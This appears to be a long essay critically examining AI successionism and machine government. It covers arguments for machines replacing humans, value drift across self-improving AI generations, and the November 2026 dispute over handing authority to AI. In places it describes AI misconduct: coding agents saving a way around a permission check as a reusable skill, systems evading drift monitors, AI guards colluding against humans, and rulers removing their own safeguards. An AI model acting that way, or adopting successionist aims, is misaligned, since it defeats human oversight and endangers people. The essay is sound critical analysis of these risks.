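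In more recent surveys about AI generally, 71 per cent of respondents expected it to make personal data less secure (The Next Web 2026, drawing on Pew surveys from 2024 to February 2026). This concern applies to the parliament of delegates, since each delegate would have to know a good deal about its citizen's politics.

None of these polls amounts to consent, because even the people who said yes were answering a hypothetical question about an unnamed machine with unstated powers. Americans also cannot consent for anyone else. But the polls contradict the assumption that almost nobody would choose machine government. If a country offered its voters a limited trial with a clear way to end it, a majority might accept.

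The alternatives would also affect whether such a vote was free. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that permanent rule by an AI was "not my preferred outcome". He saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it was better than everyone dying. If voters believed the same, many might vote for a machine ruler they did not want. Their vote would carry more weight as consent if they could choose to remain under human government without expecting a catastrophe.

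## The claim that machines should replace humans

Successionists would welcome machine rule even if people could safely refuse it, whereas the AI company employee whom Teslo quoted was resigned to it. *Alignment and succession*, an essay critical of successionism, credits the AI researcher Andrew Critch with naming the idea. It separates the claim that machines rather than humans should control the future from the claim that a universe in which only machines had experiences could be at least as good as a human one. A person can accept the second claim without the first, for example by thinking that happy machines would matter as much as happy people but that people should still decide how people live.

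### "Mind children"

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known image in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. According to the publisher's description on LibraryThing, he forecast that machines would match humans within forty years, or by about 2028. Moravec expected the human race to be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In an exchange that Elon University has put online, an interviewer called this humanity's demise. Moravec disagreed, saying that robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more make humans extinct than children make their parents extinct.

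The comparison between machines and children leaves out a lot. Parents usually choose to have children, share the world with them for decades and die of unrelated causes. Being family would not excuse grown children who threw their parents out of the house because they could make better use of it.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says that successionists are few but hold positions of great influence. A Vox article from May 2026, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, describes an invitation-only symposium that the AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held in New York in September 2025. Its subject was how to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them.

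### The argument from evolution

Proponents argue that machines should displace humans because more capable forms of life have repeatedly displaced less capable ones, and machines will become more capable than humans. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly argued in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

Even if it were natural for machines to replace humans, that would not make it desirable. A virus that wiped out humanity and went on spreading among bats would be an evolutionary success, but nobody would think this made it good. Supporters who appeal to evolution must assume that whatever it favours is good, and the virus is a counterexample. It is also doubtful that evolution has generally favoured intelligence. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which often has little to do with intelligence, and bacteria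 have thrived without it for more than three billion years.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on how machines learn from experience, extends the argument from evolution to the history of the universe. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described the universe as moving from dust to stars, then to planets that give rise to life, and now to designed beings. Living things reproduce without understanding how their own intelligence works, but he thinks people will understand the minds they design and can therefore change them. This weakens the appeal to evolution, because if people design their successors, they can also ask whether to have any, and on what terms.

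### The argument from value

A different argument starts from what makes any future worth having:

1. The world is good to the extent that it contains worthwhile experience, whoever has it.
2. Machines could produce more of this experience than humans can from the same resources.
3. A world of machines would therefore be better than a human world, and people should make way for it.

Suppose the resources that support one human life, worth 100, could instead run fifty machine minds, whose lives would be worth 10 each if they experienced anything and nothing if they didn't. If the chance that they do is *c*, their expected value is 500*c*, so replacement has the higher expected value only if *c* is above 0.2. Nobody can work out *c* from the machines' abilities. A calculator does arithmetic better than any human, but nobody thinks it experiences anything. Conscious machines could also be miserable,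 and a world full of miserable machines would be worse than an empty one.

Even if machine lives were certain to be excellent, the gain would come from creating machines rather than from removing people. Humans use roughly a ten-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, and the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Machines could leave people the whole planet and still have almost all of the Sun's energy.

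A strict maximizer would want the last fraction too. But the same reasoning would justify killing a city's thousand residents to make room for two thousand happier ones. Most people conclude from such cases that greater total well-being does not by itself justify killing anyone. A successionist who disagrees must also accept killing the city's residents.

Supporters also have to say what they want more of. *Alignment and succession* tests several popular answers by imagining as much of each as possible. Complexity, in one standard mathematical sense, is the length of the shortest program that can produce something, so a page of random letters has more of it than a page of Shakespeare. Entropy, a measure of disorder, is greatest when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas. Faggella coins his own term, "potentia", instead of using an existing one. One reader of the essay objected that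 potentia does not belong on this list, because the best version of the idea is about life growing richer while respecting human individuality. That goal is more attractive, but anyone who pursued it would have a reason to keep humans.

The essay also presents an imaginary "Forest Successionist" who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and leafier than real ones. Another reader thought this unfair and described a much better forest, with redwood-sized trees that people could climb, fruit, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. The reader is right that nobody has to consider existing forests perfect. But even this reader would not replace every forest with the new kind, because variety has value.

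### The argument from impartiality

Successionists can also argue that preferring humans is a prejudice, as it was to deny that other races, women or animals mattered. If a machine's life is as good as a human's, they argue, siding with the human is mere favouritism. Lanier says some believers think their opponents have caught a "mind virus" that makes them favour people over AI.

If machines can suffer, people should take that suffering into account, and they should take seriously the suggestion by one of the essay's readers that human control might cause AI systems an enormous amount of it. But men kept the vote when women gained it. Earlier reforms like this one extended moral protection to more people without removing it from those who already had it, whereas replacing humans with machines would remove it from humans.

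Impartiality is also a reason to reject rule by the more capable. If a machine's greater intelligence entitled it to override humans, more intelligent humans would be entitled to override less intelligent ones, which hardly anyone who opposes prejudice believes.

Some critics openly defend favouring humans. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery prefers a future in which actual human descendants spread over the planets, even if a machine future would contain more total value. Many people favour their own children in a similar way, and morality normally allows this within limits. A reader of *Alignment and succession* feels no more attachment to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to an AI civilization. That attitude is coherent, but it doesn't affect the claims of people alive when the machines arrive.

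*Alignment and succession* recommends "territoriality", the idea that people may defend their share of the universe without having to prove that they deserve it. One reader pointed out that machines could adopt the same attitude and claim everything. A safer principle would bind both sides, for example by forbidding each to take what the other needs to live. It would protect people whether or not they were better than machines or had arrived first.

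### The argument from inevitability

Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable has four steps:

1. No government or organization can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

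Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to humans whose abilities AI has enhanced. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted all four steps of the argument. Each step is a prediction, though Sutton calls them all sure to happen. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 66 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, it would have a 41 per cent chance.

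The weakest step in the argument is the one from intelligence to power. The cleverest humans mostly work for other people, although a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more, as it has between humans and chimpanzees. The lack of a world government also doesn't prove that nobody can stop developing superintelligence. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government, though they had cheap substitutes, and AI companies are unlikely to find a substitute for superintelligence.

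Even if succession were certain, that would not make it good. Everyone will die, but people still have reason to prefer a late death to an early one. Patel made a similar point when Sutton said that he was open to change because humanity's record was poor. Patel answered that a Russian who was tired of the tsar in the 1900s would still have wanted to know what kind of change was being offered. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his argument, because people cannot volunteer for something they have no power to refuse. He seems to leave them only a choice between feeling pride in their offspring and feeling horror at them.

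Sutton has usually recommended pride. In his February talk *The future of AI*, he said people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" (Sutton, 2026). NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him calling the outcome an "unalloyed good", although he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. He also expected superintelligent agents to take several decades, which would leave a lot of time to influence the result.

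The belief that advanced AI is inevitable can help make it so. An OpenAI employee known as roon, quoted in *Being Against Handoverism*, observes that organizations end up hastening advanced AI whatever their original purpose. If everyone who builds it thinks that somebody else would build it anyway, nobody has a reason to stop. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by Jan Kulveit, suggests why such people might also welcome the replacement of humans by machines. They know the arguments that AI is dangerous, but they are speeding up its development and want to see themselves as heroes. Believing that machines are humanity's rightful heirs resolves this conflict. This explains why the belief appeals to them, but it does not show that the belief is false.

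### A war over whether to build

Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a summary of his 2005 book, forecasts a great war between humans over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects that he expects to be godlike. He had been writing about the issue since *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). He expects an asteroid-sized artilect to process information 10³⁶ times faster than a human brain. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, almost as a religion, while "Terrans" oppose this because artilects might come to regard humans as pests. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and Terrans see little difference between them and the machines.

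In his forecast, household robots improve every year until people panic. Political parties form around the three positions. Assassins kill the heads of companies that build artificial brains, and saboteurs burn robot factories. The Terrans realize that they will be helpless once artilects exist, so they seize a world government, which de Garis expects by the middle of the century, and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists have expected this and armed themselves, and billions of people die.

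The Terrans' motive is another case of the commitment problem, this time between two groups of humans. That part of de Garis's forecast is plausible, but his death toll is not well supported. He extrapolates it from the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million), and no war in the eighty years since has come close to continuing that trend.

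De Garis's Terrans would kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. If killing 5 million people removed a risk that all 8 billion would die, the expected number of deaths would fall as long as that risk was above about 0.06 per cent. If the war killed 3 billion, the risk would have to be above 37.5 per cent, and victory would have to remove it permanently. Terrans who believed de Garis's forecast of billions of deaths would therefore have much less reason to start the war. The Terrans' calculation also treats living people as expendable for the sake of a better total, which is what they accuse the Cosmists of doing.

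De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and they usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. He takes this as a sign of how bitter the conflict will be. Yet he also reports that most people, himself included, were highly ambivalent, so the votes don't show that people are divided into two committed camps. The votes also weaken the Cosmist claim that refusing to build artilects would go against human nature, since about half of the people in his audiences voted against building them.

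The two camps might also reach a settlement. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) describes an earlier interview in which de Garis foresaw the Cosmists escaping from a Terran Earth. Moravec had suggested that AIs in space might leave the Earth alone for a time. This separation could satisfy both camps at first, but the Terrans would have to trust the artilects never to return.

Parts of this resemble the politics of 2026. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October Elon Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further function, and many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans. Campaigners for a treaty to ban superintelligence resemble the Terrans. Sam Altman's position is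 closer to that of the Cyborgs, since an earlier essay, *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), reports his view that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines.

But de Garis sorted people by whether they would build such machines, and the handover dispute of November was largely between people who were building them. Altman and Amodei both rejected giving up human authority, yet a Terran would have opposed them both. Declared Cosmists also don't seem to make up half of humanity. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, told Faggella's symposium that AI could remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree. Teslo told a reporter that some builders in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own, whereas de Garis's Cosmists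 would have gone to war with that force.

### Worthy descendants

A more moderate view is that AI systems could be worthy descendants who live alongside humans. This isn't successionism as defined here, because humans would not have to give way.

Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is anything that an earlier thing caused and that shares its tendencies, with or without DNA. AIs qualify because they inherit human culture, and Hanson thinks people should indulge them as they would other descendants. But he concedes that if someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, those are technically descendants too. Being a descendant in this sense therefore doesn't create a moral claim by itself. Hanson also says the descendants most worth indulging include those who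 do least harm to other descendants, and machines that pushed aside people's children would do badly by that standard.

Scott Alexander asks in *Should The Future Be Human?* what would make him willing to accept AIs as successors. His answers suggest what people would need to know about machine minds:

- Whether they are conscious. Alexander notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. It is unclear whether they need them.
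- Whether they are separate individuals. A million copies of one model might be a million minds, or something closer to a single one. If a million identical experiences count only once, the argument from value loses most of its force.
- Whether they care about art, philosophy or discovery for their own sake. A machine that wanted only paperclips would still study physics, to make better paperclip machines.

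People would also need to know whether the machines' lives went well for them, and whether the machines would respect humans once they no longer had to. Asking the machines would not settle much, because a system that learned to write from human books can describe joy and pain fluently whether or not it feels either. Researchers would need a theory of which physical processes produce experience, and evidence for it that did not depend on what the machines said.

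Individuals could act on their own judgement long before anyone settles these questions. One reader of *Alignment and succession* imagines people who admire a future AI so much that they choose it as their heir instead of having children. Nobody would be forcing this on them, and they would be deciding only for themselves. Panickssery allows a different exception, holding that it would be worth trying to leave a worthy AI behind if human extinction were nearly certain anyway.

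Torres doubts that humans could live alongside such beings for long, because humans would be useless to them and would use up resources they wanted. If this prediction about their behavior is right, the machines would not be worthy by Hanson's standard. If the machines turned out to feel nothing, sharing the world with them would have wasted electricity and sympathy, whereas letting them replace humans would have left no one whose life could go well or badly, except perhaps animals.

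## Whether machine government would stay good for humans

A machine government could begin as well as its supporters hope and still turn out badly for people born centuries later. They would benefit only if its rule both lasted and stayed good, and it could easily do one without the other. The guards and backups that protected a kind ruler from overthrow would protect it just as well if it stopped caring about people.

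Suppose a good government has a 1 per cent chance of turning bad in any year, and people have a 3 per cent chance each year of replacing a bad government with a good one. Over many centuries they would have good government 3 ÷ (1 + 3), or 75 per cent, of the time. If machines made bad governments so secure that the chance of replacing one fell to 0.1 per cent a year, that share would drop to 0.1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 9 per cent. Both figures are the same however good or bad the first government is. If nobody could ever replace a bad government, the long-run share would be zero, so being able to reverse a handover to machines matters even more over centuries than it does at the start.

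### When each system builds the next

A machine government would probably replace itself many times, because a ruler that could design a better version of itself would often have reason to. If each version kept 99 per cent of what made its predecessor good for humans, about 60 per cent would be left after fifty replacements (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

A ruling AI might go through fifty versions quickly. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime. To keep 90 per cent of what made it good for humans over a thousand generations, a line of AI rulers could lose only about one part in 10,000 per generation. Over a million generations, the limit would be about one part in 10 million.

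These sums assume that every change is a loss. A ruler might give human welfare a weight of 50 out of 100, with each new version shifting that weight by one point. Fifty downward shifts would reduce it to zero, but if upward and downward shifts are equally likely, they partly cancel, and after fifty versions the weight is typically only about seven points from where it started (√50 ≈ 7). Drift is therefore much more dangerous when something pushes it in one direction.

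*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains where such a push could come from. In its example, two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a skill, gets a high score for the task and uses it again. A later model that learns from the second agent's work may pick up the shortcut too. Something similar could happen in a machine government that scored its benefits systems by how many cases they closed. If one system closed more cases by sending confusing letters that made claimants give up, later systems might copy the practice, even though nobody had wanted people to lose their benefits.

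Inspectors might not notice when one model passes a trait to another, because the data that carries the trait may never openly mention it. Gong and colleagues cite research on this effect, called "subliminal learning". The system that evaluates new versions may also change, and if it learns from versions it approved earlier, its blind spots can grow.

Nobody knows how often this would happen over a long series of updates. Gong and colleagues caution that much of the evidence they survey shows a failure in one system rather than drift between versions. Two descendants with the same fault may also have acquired it separately. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a study in which alignment shifted over a short series of updates, but leaves open what happens over longer ones. It also says the existing proofs that a self-modifying agent will keep its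 goals apply only to idealized agents. If the process that chooses successors changes, someone has to check every earlier guarantee again.

Researchers have begun to build tools for measuring drift. *SAHOO* (2026) introduces a "Goal Drift Index", which combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of a system's output. In tests on three types of task, its safeguards let systems improve over repeated cycles while staying aligned. An AI government would be much harder to monitor, because it could keep its style and stated principles while deciding more and more cases against people. The paper also leaves open how well the index would work on a system trying to defeat it.

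A machine ruler that cared about people would have its own reason to make sure that its successor did too, and it would be far better at checking than today's human developers. But the successor might be as far beyond the ruler as the ruler was beyond its human designers. The ruler would then have to trust a mind whose reasoning it could not fully predict, as people must with the first machine.

### Small risks over long periods

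Even a ruler that never replaced itself could fail because of a software fault, a stolen password or a war. If the chance of permanent failure were 0.1 per cent each year, good government would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

| Chance of permanent failure each year | Still good after 100 years | Still good after 1,000 years | Still good after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
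| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Whether a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent is acceptable depends on how far ahead people look. Someone with sixty years to live would have a 94 per cent chance of good government for the rest of her life. But the government would almost certainly fail within 10,000 years, which matters to anyone who cares equally about people living then.

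The risk might not stay constant, though. If the ruler kept finding and repairing its weaknesses, so that a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent halved every century, the order would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting forever, because all the later centuries together would add only as much risk as the first. The risk could also rise, for example once machines no longer needed people to run their power stations.

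The risks in different years might not be independent either. Suppose the ruler is equally likely to be completely sound or to have a hidden flaw that carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year. The risk in the first year is again 0.1 per cent, but the order now has a 57 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years instead of 37 per cent. A thousand good years would also raise the chance that the ruler was sound from 50 to 88 per cent, unless a flawed ruler might be waiting to act.

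Failures can also do more harm when they happen together. One slanted model could corrupt every judge, and one flaw in a shared model could disable the courts, the army and the hospitals at the same time.

### Competition among machines

Hendrycks thinks competition would push AI systems steadily away from caring about people. Natural selection can act on anything, living or not, that varies, passes on its traits, and spreads more or less successfully because of them, and AI systems fit that description. A system willing to break the law when nobody will notice has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it.

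Animals that help each other usually share genes or can expect a favour in return. Hendrycks argues that neither would protect people for long. Humans would have little to offer much more capable machines, he says, and are far more closely related to cows than to AIs. He notes that people would not want machines to treat them as they treat cows.

A small difference in growth rates can have a large effect over time. Two machine governments might start with equal resources, with one growing by 10 per cent a year and the other by 9 per cent because it spends the difference on people. The second would have 29 per cent of their combined resources after 100 years and about 1 per cent after 500.

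The caring government's people could still live very well, since their government would have become far richer too. They would be in danger only if the other government could take what they had. If an attacker needed three times the defender's resources to win, the caring government would be safe for about 120 years. Growth at these rates could not continue for centuries on one planet, and once it slowed, spending a little on people might weaken the caring government's position less.

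In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether a caring ruler could escape the disadvantage by imitating its rivals. The ruler would save, build and arm itself exactly as a ruthless one would, and use what it gained to help people later. Carlsmith calls the idea that this would work the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he credits to Paul Christiano. If both sides disliked the waste of an arms race, they could agree to slow down.

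This would not work against a rival that valued growth for its own sake. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like" and imagines a system that burns up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A ruler that wanted to use the galaxy would not copy this, and it could not bargain for a slower race with a rival that valued racing for its own sake. Caring rulers might have other handicaps. They might refuse to lie, and they would have to protect frail human bodies and use resources to keep their values from drifting. A rival that didn't care what its successors valued could skip that last task.

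Carlsmith doesn't claim that such systems would certainly win, partly because nobody knows whether attack or defence would be easier in space. He also thinks their world might contain consciousness, invention and variety. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that leaving such systems unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent. Even if that is right, it is little comfort to humans, because the commenter might think a future full of happy machines kept most of its value even if it contained no people.

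Competition could also continue inside a single government. Hendrycks recalls that in 2010 the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese while another federal agency was urging them to eat less saturated fat. A machine government would presumably also divide its work among many systems. If the systems with the largest budgets had the most influence over their successors, the government might come to favour systems that were good at winning budgets, whatever its original aims.

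### Copying values exactly

Digital rulers could avoid some kinds of drift, because a computer can copy a file without losing anything. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that institutions run by advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of values for millions of years or longer. This would be a form of lock-in, in which values or rulers are fixed so firmly that later generations cannot change them.

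Keeping spare copies of a machine government's values makes accidental damage to them much less dangerous. Suppose the government keeps three copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of damage in a given year, and repairs any damaged copy by comparing it with the others. The chance that two or more are damaged in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance that three or more are damaged is about 0.001 per cent. These figures assume that each copy is damaged independently, which would not be true if one virus could reach them all.

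Human institutions have never been able to stay the same indefinitely. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in* points out that powerful people eventually die and that much changes when they pass power to children or allies, whereas digital people need not age. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* imagines the framers of the US Constitution returning as ghosts to interpret it in place of the Supreme Court. It suggests that such a constitution could operate indefinitely if AI enforced their answers.

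But the world would keep changing after these minds were preserved. Someone would have to explain social media to James Madison before he could decide how free speech applied to it, and the explanation could influence his answer. If he remembered what he learned from each case, he would gradually become a different judge, but if the machines reset him every time, he would always depend on newer systems to describe the next case. A perfect copy would also keep any mistakes in the original.

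Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's claim is about what would be technically possible, and it applies to cruel values as much as to kind ones. It is still a good answer to the calculation in which only 60 per cent of the original remains after fifty versions. A test that lets each version differ by 1 per cent from the one before would allow that whole decline. If the government instead compared every version with the original, the same limit would stop the decline at 1 per cent.

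### One ruler or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which might be a machine, a dictator or a democratic world government. A singleton that cared about humans would have no ruthless rival whose growth it had to match, but it would have to prevent new rivals from arising anywhere, including among the systems that worked for it.

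Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this kind of control, and it frightens him. The ruler might have to forbid the creation of certain minds and restrict population growth, new technology and the build-up of weapons. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He also fears that a world under such control would stop learning.

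A singleton that could suppress every rival could also suppress anyone who tried to correct it. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of turning bad each year and nobody could then remove it, its chance of still being good would fall to 75 per cent after about 290 years and keep falling. The replaceable governments in the first example were ten times as likely to turn bad each year, but people could expect good government 75 per cent of the time indefinitely.

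Several AI systems might instead guard against one another, joining forces if one of them tried to seize power. Hendrycks calls this an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's image of people who give up power in exchange for order. He models it on how human groups have combined to stop one strong individual from dominating everyone else.

Suppose five equally strong guards each have a 10 per cent chance of turning against people. If they fail independently, the chance that at least three turn is about 0.9 per cent. If they all run on the same model and share its flaws, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. Hendrycks adds that the arrangement fails if one guard becomes stronger than the rest combined, and that collusion among the guards against humans would be catastrophic.

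A defence pact between AI systems protects only its members, which might not include people. The AI guards could live in stable peace with each other while dividing up the farmland. Hendrycks therefore wants humans to remain part of the arrangement and suggests designing AI systems so that they cannot work properly unless people are doing well. He compares this to corals, which shelter algae and receive up to 90 per cent of the organic material the algae make. But the algae benefit from the exchange, while machines would have a reason to remove a dependence that only slowed them down. Hendrycks concedes that AI systems might eventually evolve to escape it.

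### Rulers that bind themselves

A ruler that cares about people has a reason to make sure it keeps caring. It would refuse an upgrade it expected to make it indifferent, much as a devoted doctor would refuse a drug that would make her stop caring about her patients. Human rulers have often changed once they had power, but few could inspect and protect their own motives.

A machine ruler could bind itself by installing what Hendrycks calls an "artificial conscience", a separate module that examines each action the system is considering and rules out the immoral ones. This would help only if the ruler could not remove the module later, so someone or something else would have to protect it. Anything able to protect it against the ruler's wishes would hold the highest power in the state. A module that judged one action at a time might also approve every step of a gradual decline.

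A war could give a ruler reason to remove its restraints. Hendrycks describes leaders who are sure they will be defeated unless they give their AI weapons more freedom, and who accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of those weapons. A machine ruler trying to protect its people would face the same choice. It might remove its own safeguards and then be unable to restore them.

### Whether successors would return a kindness

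Another hope is that today's most advanced machine will treat humans well because it will itself become obsolete. If it mistreats humans, it sets an example that its own successor could follow. Each generation would look after the one before in the hope that the next would do the same.

A machine can have an incentive to look after people if setting this example makes its own safe retirement more likely. Suppose looking after people lowers the machine's payoff by 1 unit, and safe retirement is worth 20 units to it. If the example raises the chance of safe retirement by 10 percentage points, it is worth 2 units, for a net gain of 1. If the increase is below 5 points, the machine does better by abandoning people.

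The custom would last only if each machine cared what happened to it after it lost power and its successor took the example seriously. A successor might decide that the custom covered older machines but not humans. A machine that could build loyalty to itself into its successor would not need to set an example. And if a generation expected no successor, it would have nothing to gain from the custom, which would weaken the previous generation's reason to follow it.

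Raising AI like a child, as Mossakowski and Grass propose, would also not guarantee that it treated people well in return. A machine could have an exact record of how people had treated it without that record affecting its decisions.

### The cost of freezing today's mistakes

Preserving a machine ruler's values could be disastrous if those values were wrong. If the British Parliament of 1750 had given power to a machine that shared its values and never changed them, slavery might still be legal in the colonies and women might still have no vote. People today probably also have moral blind spots, and by definition they cannot list them all.

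The philosopher William MacAskill argues that a very good future is fragile, partly by citing present-day wrongs. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), he also discusses treating the value of a future as the product of several factors. On this view, a society that got five factors 80 per cent right would achieve only about 33 per cent of what was possible (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If it got one of them completely wrong, its future would have no value, however well it did on the others.

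A serious objection to comparing every new ruler with the original is that the test would prevent reform as well as corruption. The Parliament of 1750 would have regarded many later reforms as a decline in values. A machine would need some way to tell whether its views had changed because of a good argument or because systems with the new views had won more resources. This would be hard to tell because a clever system can usually find an argument for what already suits it.

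One compromise would be to make a few protections permanent, such as every person's right to food, safety and a home, and let the rest of the ruler's values develop. Mistakes in a short list would probably do less harm than mistakes in a complete moral code. However, the ruler would still have to interpret the list. It might decide, for example, that a computer simulation of a person counted as the person, and that a simulated home would therefore satisfy the right to a home.

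Hendrycks argues that trusting a wiser machine to correct its makers' mistakes without such protections depends on three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans when machines act on them, and that a machine which knew them would obey them. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about a third. He gives the example of a machine that becomes convinced it should maximize pleasure and concludes that humans take up too much space and energy.

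### Whether any human role would be safe

People would depend less on a ruler's values if they had a place in the world that nobody had a reason to take from them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) formally defines this idea as a "human-compatible equilibrium".

The definition builds on a game in which two players each submit a computer program to act for them. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player, after seeing the other's program, would want to replace her own. To include a human, Critch and Krueger represent her by a program, P, that models how she makes decisions. She is in a human-compatible equilibrium with an AI system, Q, if P and Q are in equilibrium and P's behaviour with Q very accurately predicts how she would behave with Q.

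Their example of someone who lacks this security is Alice, a business owner who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire companies to get their pages to the top of search results. To keep up, she lets such a company choose the layout and then the headlines, and finally lets it write every post. Nobody forces her out, but at each stage she does better by giving up a little more of the work.

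Critch and Krueger give three reasons why humans might have no secure place among machines: humans may be too slow, they may make worse decisions, and their minds cannot be inspected the way a computer's records can. Critch and Krueger hope that good models of human decision-making could help machines trust people by predicting when they will cooperate. But a model that predicts a person accurately and runs a thousand times faster than she thinks might also be able to do her job.

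They mention a simple game in which no machine can take a human's place. The other player asks "Are you human?" and rewards only someone who passes the check. Many jobs that people expect to keep, such as priest or poet, are partly like this. If a person costs 30 and a machine could do the same work for 3, the person keeps the job only if someone will pay at least 27 extra for a human. Carlsmith observes that people who expect to keep such jobs are assuming that the customers will be humans who still have money to spend. If that money came from the machine government, the priests and poets would depend on its goodwill too.

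Mossakowski and Grass suggest that surprise, creativity and other specifically human qualities could give advanced AI a reason to cooperate with people. A curious machine might well value these qualities, but a few thousand interesting people might be enough to satisfy it, which would not help the rest of humanity.

People may not need to compete as workers. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. The children don't have to be good at guarding to be safe, and humans under machine rule would likewise not have to be good at governing. But humans, like the children, would be safe only while someone powerful continued to care about them.

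The most promising role for people may be one that deliberately uses the "Are you human?" check. A law could require human consent before the ruler changed its values, and no machine could give that consent, however good its judgement. People could still agree to reforms, but the ruler could not drift away from them without asking. Since the machines could get any benefit of this arrangement faster without it, it would last only if they kept following the law voluntarily or people could make them.

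## Whether humans could stay in charge instead

A rule that machines must ask for human consent works only while people can enforce it, which is a reason not to hand government over to machines. In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said publicly that they wanted humans to stay in charge. They said much less about how this could work once machines were far more capable than people.

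### The dispute of November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that executives were resisting a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. The claim came from unnamed sources. People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions also told Mills of a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Mills does not say how many employees share this view.

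The remarks by named people are vaguer. Press reports said Altman rejected a gradual handover, but the words Mills quotes, "I want people to have the agency over the future", leave open which decisions people should keep. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Common Dreams, he added that a good outcome would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to.

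Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it was extremely common for people in AI safety circles to expect a handover, but that only some of them thought it would be good. He had made the same point in an October lecture at Harvard, where he said that people in the industry agree on this future because they think it is inevitable, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own views rather than OpenAI's. Ball's claim is weaker than the one Mills's sources made about Anthropic, because someone who expects a handover may be working to prevent it.

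Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. The remark about resources is the hardest to reconcile with his distinction between tasks and governance, because letting a machine settle everyone's income comes close to letting it govern, while letting it brake a car gives it almost no political authority. He offered that economy as one possibility, however, and not as a recommendation.

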